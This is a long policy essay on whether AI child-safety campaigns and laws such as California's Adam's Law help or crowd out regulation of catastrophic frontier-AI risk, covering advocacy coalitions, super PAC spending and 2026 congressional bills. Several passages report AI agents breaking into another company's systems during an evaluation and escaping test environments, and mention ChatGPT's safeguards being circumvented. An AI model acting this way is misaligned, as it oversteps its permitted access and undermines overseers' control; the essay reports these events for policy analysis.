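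Some on the left had disliked the alliance from the start. Spitfire News objected that a Humans First organiser had presented Marsha Blackburn's AI framework as a way to hold the industry accountable, and shared Techdirt's suspicions about Blackburn's aims for the Kids Online Safety Act. At a Humans First town hall, McCoy acknowledged that he had made "weird bedfellows" in the fight. That reply works if everyone wants the same law, but it is less convincing for a child-safety law whose supporters disagree about what children need protecting from.

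After the split, Humans First turned to data centres. That summer it co-hosted a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which drew more than 30 people on a day of wildfire smoke and flooding. Renee Spaziani, a local resident who helped organise it, had only just learned who Kremer was, and said she was focused on stopping the data centre. Leicht had predicted that a popular movement would drift from catastrophic risk to more familiar grievances, and Humans First moved in that direction within months. But Kremer still made the case for AI safety to lawmakers in Washington.

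Opponents accused Humans First of manufacturing its support. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argues that people linked to effective altruism "harvested" views that conservatives like Bannon already held. Logan Dobson of the firm Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated. Kremer replied that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, and that she was "not for sale".

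The critics are right about where Humans First came from. The Center for AI Safety received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Kremer said that Humans First had not yet repaid its loan from the center, but would not say how large the loan was. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. But the people in Kenilworth had their own reasons for being there, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The critics can fairly question whether these people's anger, though real, amounts to support for rules on frontier models.

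### The first advertisement in Tennessee

Public First Action has far more money. The nonprofit campaigns for AI safeguards and funds three super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its founders are Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

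On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. The same day, the group launched its first advertisement in Tennessee, supporting Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and her national AI bill, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. Blackburn was running for governor and had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026). The group was therefore praising an ally on state AI laws for bills that few Tennesseans would object to.

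Public First Action also sent candidates a questionnaire that asked about protecting children, as well as transparency, workers, national security and whistleblowers. By June, it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. Stewart named "protecting children" first among the causes he called nonpartisan, ahead of workers and keeping advanced technology from China, in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. In July the group announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

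Its rival, Leading the Future, had started earlier. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that the network would spend $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

| | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
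| What it wants | Safeguards for powerful AI, and no preemption unless federal rules are stronger | A national framework with lighter regulation |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million by July 2026, not to be used on elections | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, about $100 million; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
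| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values | American Mission |

CNBC (2026) calculated that the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress by the end of June. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million in spending on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in Manhattan. As a state legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models.

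### Children, AI or neither?

No one seems to have published a count of how many of these advertisements mentioned children. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns from the midterms and found that advertisements on both sides often did not mention AI. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported that none of the advertisements in the first primaries in Texas and North Carolina had yet mentioned AI.

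Instead, the networks told voters what they wanted to hear. American Mission called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior", and Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "back against MAGA", although the money for both came from Leading the Future. Public First Action's Democratic super PAC likewise presented Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as a fighter against Trump and immigration raids. Its advertisement didn't mention a data centre that was a live issue in her district.

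Carson said that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worry more about the cost of living and corruption, which he considered inseparable from AI. He did not mention children. A well-funded super PAC would presumably have used child safety more if it won votes as reliably as some advocates hope. But these advertisements were meant to elect particular people, and a candidate's record on immigration may do that better than any message about AI. In the Tennessee advertisement, the nonprofit was instead promoting bills.

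Bores's race was the main exception to the silence about AI. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes an advertisement from Public First Action's network that praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's side ran an advertisement attacking him over support he received in 2022 from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. It included the question "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

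Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter regulation, used "AI safety" to mean protecting children when it attacked the sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law about catastrophic risk that has little to do with children. Its advertisers evidently expected Manhattan Democrats to find this use of the phrase natural, as the witnesses had in their written statements to the Senate.

Reporters have described fewer than twenty of the two networks' advertisements in any detail. Only two of those are known to mention children, the one for Blackburn and the one against Bores. This is a poor sample, because reporters choose advertisements that make a good story, but it gives no sign that either network made children its main theme.

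Children appeared more often in public messages that were not about a particular election race. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, was paying influencers to promote American AI. One suggested script had influencers warn that China might get "personal data from me and my kids". Demand Progress, which opposes Leading the Future, launched a website tracking the network's spending. Its adviser Colin McGlynn began his case against the network by citing chatbots accused of flirting with children.

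Democratic candidates' own campaigns talked about technology much more openly. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) identified 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic advertisements criticised technology companies or AI, at a cost of perhaps $60 million. The group wants Democrats to keep running such advertisements, so it has reason to count generously. The advertisements' most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption, and protecting children was one of several others. Campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so their advertisements are better evidence of what moves voters than advocates' hopes are.

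### Who is paying?

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue, yet it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* explains that super PACs must disclose who funds them, but when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the nonprofit's name. According to the article, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic, its only known donor, had forbidden the use of its money on elections, so the article concludes that the $5.5 million must have come from donors who remained anonymous.

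By early November, the sum Public First Action had given the three super PACs had grown to about $24 million, according to Koltai's figures. Anthropic's restriction also matters less than it appears, because a group with $40 million reserved for public education can spend more of its other donations on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

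Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, but its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was promoting the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy".

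Leading the Future names the donors to its main super PAC, but Build American AI does not have to name its own. The Campaign Legal Center has also accused Think Big and American Mission, in the same network, of concealing who was really making their advertisements. Its complaint to election regulators said that each had paid over 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware companies that had registered on the same day and used mail centres as addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

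Secrecy hurts Public First Action more because the group asks voters to trust it over companies that keep secrets. One of its super PACs also drew suspicion by spending more than $950,000 on Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had succeeded Stewart in Congress. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, told Wieder that the support looked like old-fashioned politics. The group said it backed her because she had worked on AI regulation.

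### Does Anthropic want to protect children?

Anthropic's stated reasons for its donations have little to do with children. In February it listed "protecting children" among the things good policy would do, but none of the four priorities it then set out for Public First Action's allies was about children. Those priorities were transparency about frontier models, strong federal rules without weak preemption, export controls on chips, and regulation of the nearest serious risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. When Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million donation on July 21, it wrote about Mythos, hospitals and the energy grid, and did not mention children.

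Public First Action's largest known donor cares mainly about catastrophe, yet the group's first advertisement in Tennessee was partly about children. This gives some support to the charge that people worried about catastrophe are using child safety to disguise their real concern. However, the group was asking for support for real children's legislation, and its questionnaire openly mentioned national security. Describing a law on frontier models as a law for children would be more deceptive, and that is closer to what Leading the Future did in its advertisement against Bores.

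Rival super PACs also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would favour itself. The company answered in advance that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that the duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That is a fair answer to the claim that it wants to burden small competitors, but it does not cover all of Anthropic's proposals. Limits on chip exports and on copying American models would hold back Chinese rivals, whatever their effect on security.

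Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI laboratories. He was more worried that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt the companies. A parents' group fighting an AI company in court has no such reason to hold back, which is another argument for working with one.

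## Can rules written for children lead to oversight of the most powerful models?

Some people who care about both subjects are less interested in attention or votes than in what a child-safety law makes a company do. A law that only makes OpenAI check users' ages does not regulate the model itself. But if a law makes OpenAI test a model before release and answer to an outside auditor, they think lawmakers could later demand the same for models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

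### The trouble with age gates

Leicht took roughly this position in 2025, soon after the Raines sued OpenAI. He saw child safety as a rare political opening and feared that lawmakers would waste it on "narrow solutions" such as age gates and special modes for children. He expected companies to support these because a quick fix would end the pressure for regulation. OpenAI had already announced parental controls and age prediction.

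Leicht doubts that age limits work. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or pester their parents for an adult one. Others move to worse services, as he says happened when states like Louisiana restricted pornography. When Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose sharply, and he thinks minors accounted for much of the increase. Checks strict enough to prevent all this would intrude on everyone's privacy. His examples show that many children get round age checks, but not how many the checks keep out, so his claim that they "really work nowhere" is too strong.

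His more original point is that once a child-safety rule exists, a company can respond to any new tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school did something wrong. Each parental control that a law adds is another thing the company can say a grieving parent missed. Adam's Law partly guards against this by stating that compliance does not relieve a company of its duties under other laws, but a company could still make the argument to a jury or a newspaper.

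Leicht considers the suicides the most visible part of a larger problem, which is how people will keep their independence as AI systems become more persuasive and learn more about them. He also worried that if narrow rules made the visible cases go away, political support for addressing the larger problem would fade. California's experience so far is mixed evidence for this. Newsom signed SB 243, which consists largely of reminders and hotlines, and legislators came back within a year with a much stricter law. But it was another law for children, and Leicht had wanted them to use the political momentum on frontier AI.

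He said he did not know exactly what should replace the narrow rules, but he leaned towards letting legislators decide what safety results they want and license private organisations to work out how companies should achieve them. Detailed rules about chatbots might look silly in a few years, and companies can train a model to pass a fixed test. However, he recommended this approach for near-term harms rather than long-term risks, so his proposal would not automatically extend to catastrophic ones.

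### Testing a car seat

Three people whom Transformer interviewed in late 2025 also wanted more than age gates, but they would start in different places.

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares AI models to car seats. A new car seat has to go through testing, and if the child flies through the car window, "you can't use that car seat". Weiss thinks that making developers look for what their product does wrong and how to stop it would also help against chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

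Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, distinguishes between regulating harms and regulating how companies build products. She would ideally regulate how products are built, an approach known as safety by design, because it can also deal with harms nobody has thought of yet. She points out that adults fall for a chatbot's flattery too and would benefit from protection against it. She calls the alternative, teaching children not to trust systems they will use for decades, "mad".

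Livingstone is probably right about adults, but protecting every user is different from preventing a catastrophe. A less flattering chatbot might be better for a lonely 40-year-old but just as likely to explain how to culture a virus.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would begin with the general rules. He wants the federal government to require frontier companies to be open about their safety and security practices and to have them audited, with harm to children among the risks covered. He is glad that policymakers take child safety seriously, but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". The patchwork has since grown. New York's law stops a chatbot from using what a minor told it in an earlier session, whereas Adam's Law lets a parent turn such memory on.

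The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, a key organiser of the declaration that left and right signed in New Orleans, is the most confident that child-safety rules will extend to other risks. He told TechCrunch, in an interview republished in Powered by AI's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, that once companies have to test children's products before release, people will want "a few other requirements". They might ask companies to test whether a model can help terrorists make bioweapons, and then whether a superintelligence could overthrow the US government.

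The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains the first step, a demand that companies test chatbots "like drugs" for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Well before the Raines sued, the institute had asked for the later steps in its *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024): licences for the most advanced models, and independent auditors with the authority to block a release. Tegmark has been open about this plan, which he described to a reporter.

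### The rise and fall of AB 1064

California's AB 1064, the bill Weiss had lobbied for, is the best single test of these ideas. Democratic Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025 as the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. At that point it covered much more than chatbots. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025), from her office, lists a new standards board, risk ratings, evaluations before and after release, a public registry, incident reports and periodic independent audits.

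According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the April draft, *AB 1064* (2025), the bill covered any AI system that children were likely to use or that someone applied to a child, including software that decides school admissions. The bill also banned some products for minors, including companion chatbots that could foreseeably offer a child therapy, cause a harmful attachment or manipulate the child into harmful behaviour.

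The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 12 on June 2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025), and the bill still required audits at that point. The Senate then removed most of the bill's contents. According to the California Legislature's final analysis, *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the amendments removed provisions that had "raised opposition concerns". Supporters said that the bill's author had accepted a narrower version because of the state's budget problems. Both explanations could be true, since a new regulator costs money and the industry did not want one.

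| | AB 1064, April 2025 | AB 1064 as vetoed | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI that children are likely to use, or that someone applies to them | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots |
| Duty before release | Impact assessment of high-risk products | No assessment, but the chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of listed harms | Risk assessment of each new or substantially modified chatbot |
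| Independent audits | Periodic, from July 2028 | None | First by 2029, then every two years |
| Incident reports | Companies must file them | None | The public can report to the company or the attorney general |
| New regulator | Nine-member board | None | None |

Only the ban on companion chatbots survived from the April draft's bans, and it was hard to comply with. A company could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

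A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that no general-purpose model could meet this standard without shutting out everyone under 18. For example, a chatbot that gives ordinary weight-loss tips might encourage a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. The coalition also brought up a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa, a case where strict accuracy is arguably the wrong policy. CCIA's *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025) added that children have a constitutional right to receive information, and cited the Supreme Court decision that struck down an earlier California law.

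The coalition had a point about the standard. Nobody can show that a language model will never encourage disordered eating, for much the same reason that nobody can show it will never help someone make a weapon. The Senate had removed the assessments and audits, which suit this kind of product better because they can measure how often and how badly a model fails.

Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. His message called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but said that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on use by minors, who need to learn how to use AI safely. The bill no longer contained safety audits by then, so the veto is weak evidence against Weiss's approach. The Senate amendments are better evidence, because they show how easily legislators will trade away the parts of a child-safety bill that might have had wider uses.

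### How the audits came back

Proposals for audits returned almost immediately. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media launched a ballot initiative that would have required audits of AI tools aimed at young people, according to PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules*. The joint measure with OpenAI also included audits. After its sponsors halted it, legislators built on its framework in two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). When AB 2023 passed the Assembly, Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework", which is an equally good argument for auditing their work on bioweapons.

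SB 1119 became Adam's Law after passing the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI had opposed AB 1064 but supported both the ballot measure and Adam's Law, so it apparently prefers audits to a flat ban, perhaps because the audits are not very demanding.

The bill's requirements became less demanding over the summer. The version the committee analysed in July required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, who would also have published a yearly report and given researchers access to anonymised results. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an audit every two years, plus one before any update that the company's own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The attorney general receives a summary and needs a reason to request the full audit report. The signed text no longer includes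 the yearly report or access for researchers, and it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032.

Legislators also softened the crisis rules. A company that detects an imminent threat of suicide may either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

### Which tools would reach further?

Pre-release testing has the most obvious use beyond protecting children. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it offers Californians a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. It must describe its tests, and if it used only publicly available ones, it must explain why. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot, so OpenAI will need people and procedures for these assessments.

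But the law covers only harm to a child who uses the chatbot. A model could do well on every required test and still help an adult make a pathogen. Legislators could fix that by adding to the list of harms, as Tegmark expects. They would also have to make the duty begin earlier, because Adam's Law applies when a company makes a chatbot available to the public, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

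Even a broad test before release would miss some dangers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* calls such testing "necessary but not sufficient" for advanced AI, because some capabilities show up only in use. People got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been thoroughly tested. Adam's Law also lacks the last part of Weiss's comparison, because no official has to approve a chatbot before children can use it. The law does require the company to take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

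Independent audits would also carry over well to frontier models, since an auditor of any kind of safety needs independence and access to confidential information. Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section because legislators did not know whether AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors and set standards for them, would become law. The version that applies without AB 1405 forbids the company from tying the auditor's payment to the result and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. A register like the one in AB 1405 could be useful for frontier models too.

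The audits themselves would be less useful, because they mainly check whether a company has followed its child-safety policies. The law guarantees auditors access to documents but does not mention access to the model. It lets a company reuse an audit done under another law if the scope is similar, but an audit of catastrophic risk under Illinois's SB 315 would be unlikely to qualify.

Frontier laws are already stronger than child-safety laws on incident reporting. SB 53 sets developers a deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Adam's Law has no such deadline and relies on outsiders to report problems to the company or complain to the attorney general. This can work for children, because a parent may find a child's conversation with a model on a phone, but it would not work if a model nearly escaped its developer's control inside a laboratory, where only the company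 can see what happened. Child-safety advocates could borrow from SB 53's approach to incident reporting.

A duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, could cover almost anything, depending on whom the company owes it to. A duty to act in users' best interests, which polls suggest is popular, might have protected Adam Raine, but it would not protect people whom a user attacks. The duty would cover catastrophic risk only if companies owed it to the public. That wider duty would also be vaguer, and the White House objects to open-ended liability even in rules for children.

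Product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product, can discourage companies from risking many kinds of harm. It works best when there is a known victim and the company can afford to pay. A developer whose model helped to kill thousands of people might go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families, and nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full size of these risks.

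Adam's Law also limits what families can sue over. They can sue if a child is harmed because a company had no proper crisis protocol or failed to take reasonable measures against harmful replies. Only public prosecutors can enforce the requirements for a risk assessment and an audit. Parents, who have the strongest reason to take action against a company, therefore cannot directly enforce the two requirements that would be most useful against catastrophic risk.

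Age assurance would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A model that escapes human control is just as dangerous when all its users are over 18, and most people capable of building a biological weapon are adults. Under Adam's Law, companies can rely on an age bracket supplied by a phone's operating system or an app store, which doesn't show what the user intends to do. Weiss may be right that rules for children depend on age assurance, but it is the part of his programme that would help everyone else least.

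### One law for both?

Utah came close to the arrangement Brundage wanted, though at state level. On January 27, 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, presented a bill on frontier models by telling a committee about Adam Raine. Like Adam's father, Fiefia accused OpenAI of rushing out the model because of a competitor, and said "a teenager paid the price" (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). This connects the two subjects fairly, because a company that cuts testing short to beat a competitor may miss both kinds of danger.

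The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, would have required developers to publish a public safety plan dealing with catastrophic harm, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Developers whose chatbots minors were likely to use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The Better Utah Institute, which supported the bill, says these duties would have applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

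The bill died on March 6, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes its death to pressure from the White House. Three months earlier, Trump's executive order had told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, but including child protection in a frontier bill evidently did not spare the bill from opposition. It is unclear whether the child protection plans would have survived in a separate bill, but child-safety groups now have a reason to be wary of combining them with frontier rules.

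The European Union's AI Act bans systems that harm people by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, and also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These provisions are separate, and neither grew out of the other. Bauer-Kahan's original bill used the European law as a model but covered only AI that affects children. In this case the general law came before the children's bill, the reverse of what Tegmark predicts.

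No American state seems to have extended a child-safety duty to catastrophic risk. Adam's Law comes closest, giving adults many of the children's protections if a company does not determine its users' ages. By contrast, senators narrowed the GUARD Act by limiting its suicide offence to minors. California passed SB 53 separately from its child-safety bills, and Illinois required audits of frontier developers before California required them for children's chatbots.

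It is too early to say that Tegmark was wrong. The first risk assessments under Adam's Law are not due until July 2027, and many companies will not need an audit before 2029. If anyone proposes adding bioweapons to the list of harms, it may well be Encode. The group campaigns on frontier models and also backed AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. In the summer of 2026, Encode was urging legislators to strengthen SB 1119, but still as a law for children.

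## Did child safety displace catastrophic risk in Congress?

Concern about children does not seem to have pushed catastrophic risk off Congress's agenda in the second half of 2026. Between July and early December, members of both parties introduced or drafted at least half a dozen proposals about frontier models. They were also still working on bills to protect children, but mostly kept the two subjects separate.

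The change in Congress began before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Bullock dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and Trahan and Obernolte released their draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. The July incident gave supporters of frontier bills a real example to cite.

### A definition that leaves out suicide

Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of the six sponsors mentions children in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In it, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that "just this week" an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment, and Suhas Subramanyam,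 a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses catastrophe in almost the same sense as California's SB 53. It sets the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident and covers similar causes, including unsupervised acts by a model that would be murder or theft if a person committed them.

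If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the bill, because they would not be a single incident. The July break-in would not have counted either, but OpenAI would probably have had to report it, because the bill treats any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The very largest would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

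The bill mentions children only in an exception. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic risk, but would preserve "laws protecting minors". The June draft had no such exception. By adding it, Trahan and Obernolte came close to the clear carve-out that Bullock recommended.

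### Kill switches and a duty of care

Congress had dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with their fears of extinction. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do it quickly, NPR reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

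Two of the bills were about "kill switches". The House version, by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu wanted to prevent "catastrophic harm". In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch themselves.

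Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a vote if nobody objects. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he thought this was the only near-term option because a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Bolt (2026) defended the objection in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, on the conservative site Townhall.

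The more ambitious Senate proposal came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, together with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under a duty of care, developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gives these terms, summarising a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text. A few days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce an "AI safety bill", apparently this one.

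Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the questioning at the parents' hearing in 2025, were asking for a vote on a bill to set up a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote to Senate leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to computer networks, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of the Senate bills had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

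In the House, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push for urgent AI regulation. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) attributes the push to concern about cyberattacks and national security. But Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and sent members home until after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

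### After the election

On November 19, Beyer, the California Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense without explaining it and does not mention children. Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models "break out of test environments", and listed threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security.

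A fuller draft followed within about two weeks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it the toughest of three serious frontier bills. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research.

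The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could have helped the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, but probably not the Raines, because Adam was a ChatGPT user rather than a third party. Most of the act's requirements would not take effect for 18 months.

The other two bills were the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act, by the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act dropped the July version's override of stronger state laws, so none of the three bills would override them. Obernolte, who had led the July version with her, was not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

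By December, the main frontier bills in Congress would leave in place state laws on both child safety and catastrophic risk. This eases the worry that laws like SB 53 would lose parents' support if only child-safety laws were exempt from federal override. The Senate draft, however, would still have overridden state laws.

The table compares the main proposals with the GUARD Act, the leading federal bill on children's chatbots.

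| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Catastrophe or children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan, Obernolte | Safety frameworks, audits, emergency orders | Catastrophe, with state laws on minors left alone |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Trahan | Independent evaluation and power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws | Catastrophe |
| Senate "kill switch" bill | Kennedy | Make companies able to shut their AI down | Catastrophe, mainly loss of control |
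| Senate draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Catastrophe |
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI | Mainly catastrophe |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Government testing, safety standards, liability | Catastrophe |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal and others | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors | Children |

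None of these proposals seriously tries to do both. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but only by leaving children to the states.

### The meeting that Cruz cancelled

Cruz provides the best evidence that child safety displaced catastrophic risk to some extent. His committee had scheduled a markup, a session for amending and voting on bills, before the August recess. According to Stan, Cruz cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. It is unclear which AI bills the committee would have considered.

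A committee chairman with limited time publicly put children first, which is the kind of trade-off that people who call child safety a distraction had warned about. But the delay was short. By mid-September, Cruz was working with Klobuchar and Thune on biological and nuclear risks and said the committee might hold a markup after all. He may also have had other reasons for cancelling, since child safety is an easy explanation to give.

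Child safety bills had got further through Congress, however. The GUARD Act had passed a Senate committee, though not the full Senate, and no frontier bill appears to have got even that far by early December. In September, Johnson, Trump, Paul and the legislative calendar were bigger obstacles to frontier bills than competition from child safety bills.

### "I immediately reacted to it as a mother"

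Outside Congress, some parents stopped treating child safety and catastrophic risk as separate subjects. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published by CNN on September 28, carried the subtitle "Could AI end humanity before their kids grow up?" It begins with Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, DC, who read AI insiders' warnings about extinction on her phone just after taking her children to school.

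Kinder had left the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to start an organisation on AI and jobs, so she already knew that AI might disrupt society. But she told CNN that this time she reacted "as a mother", whose first task was to keep her children alive.

For Kinder, protecting children from AI meant preventing a catastrophe. The laws politicians had passed to protect children would do almost nothing to prevent one, because New York's ban on flattery and California's crisis protocols apply to conversations with a chatbot. SB 53 barely concerns children, but it comes closer to addressing her fear.

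Kinder's story also complicates the strategy of reaching parents through "side roads" such as companion chatbots, because insiders' warnings led her directly to fear for her children. Being a parent made those warnings more frightening. Her case is unusual because she worked on AI policy, and one news story cannot show how many parents reacted the same way. But it suggests that a campaigner can talk about children and extinction in the same sentence without misleading anyone.

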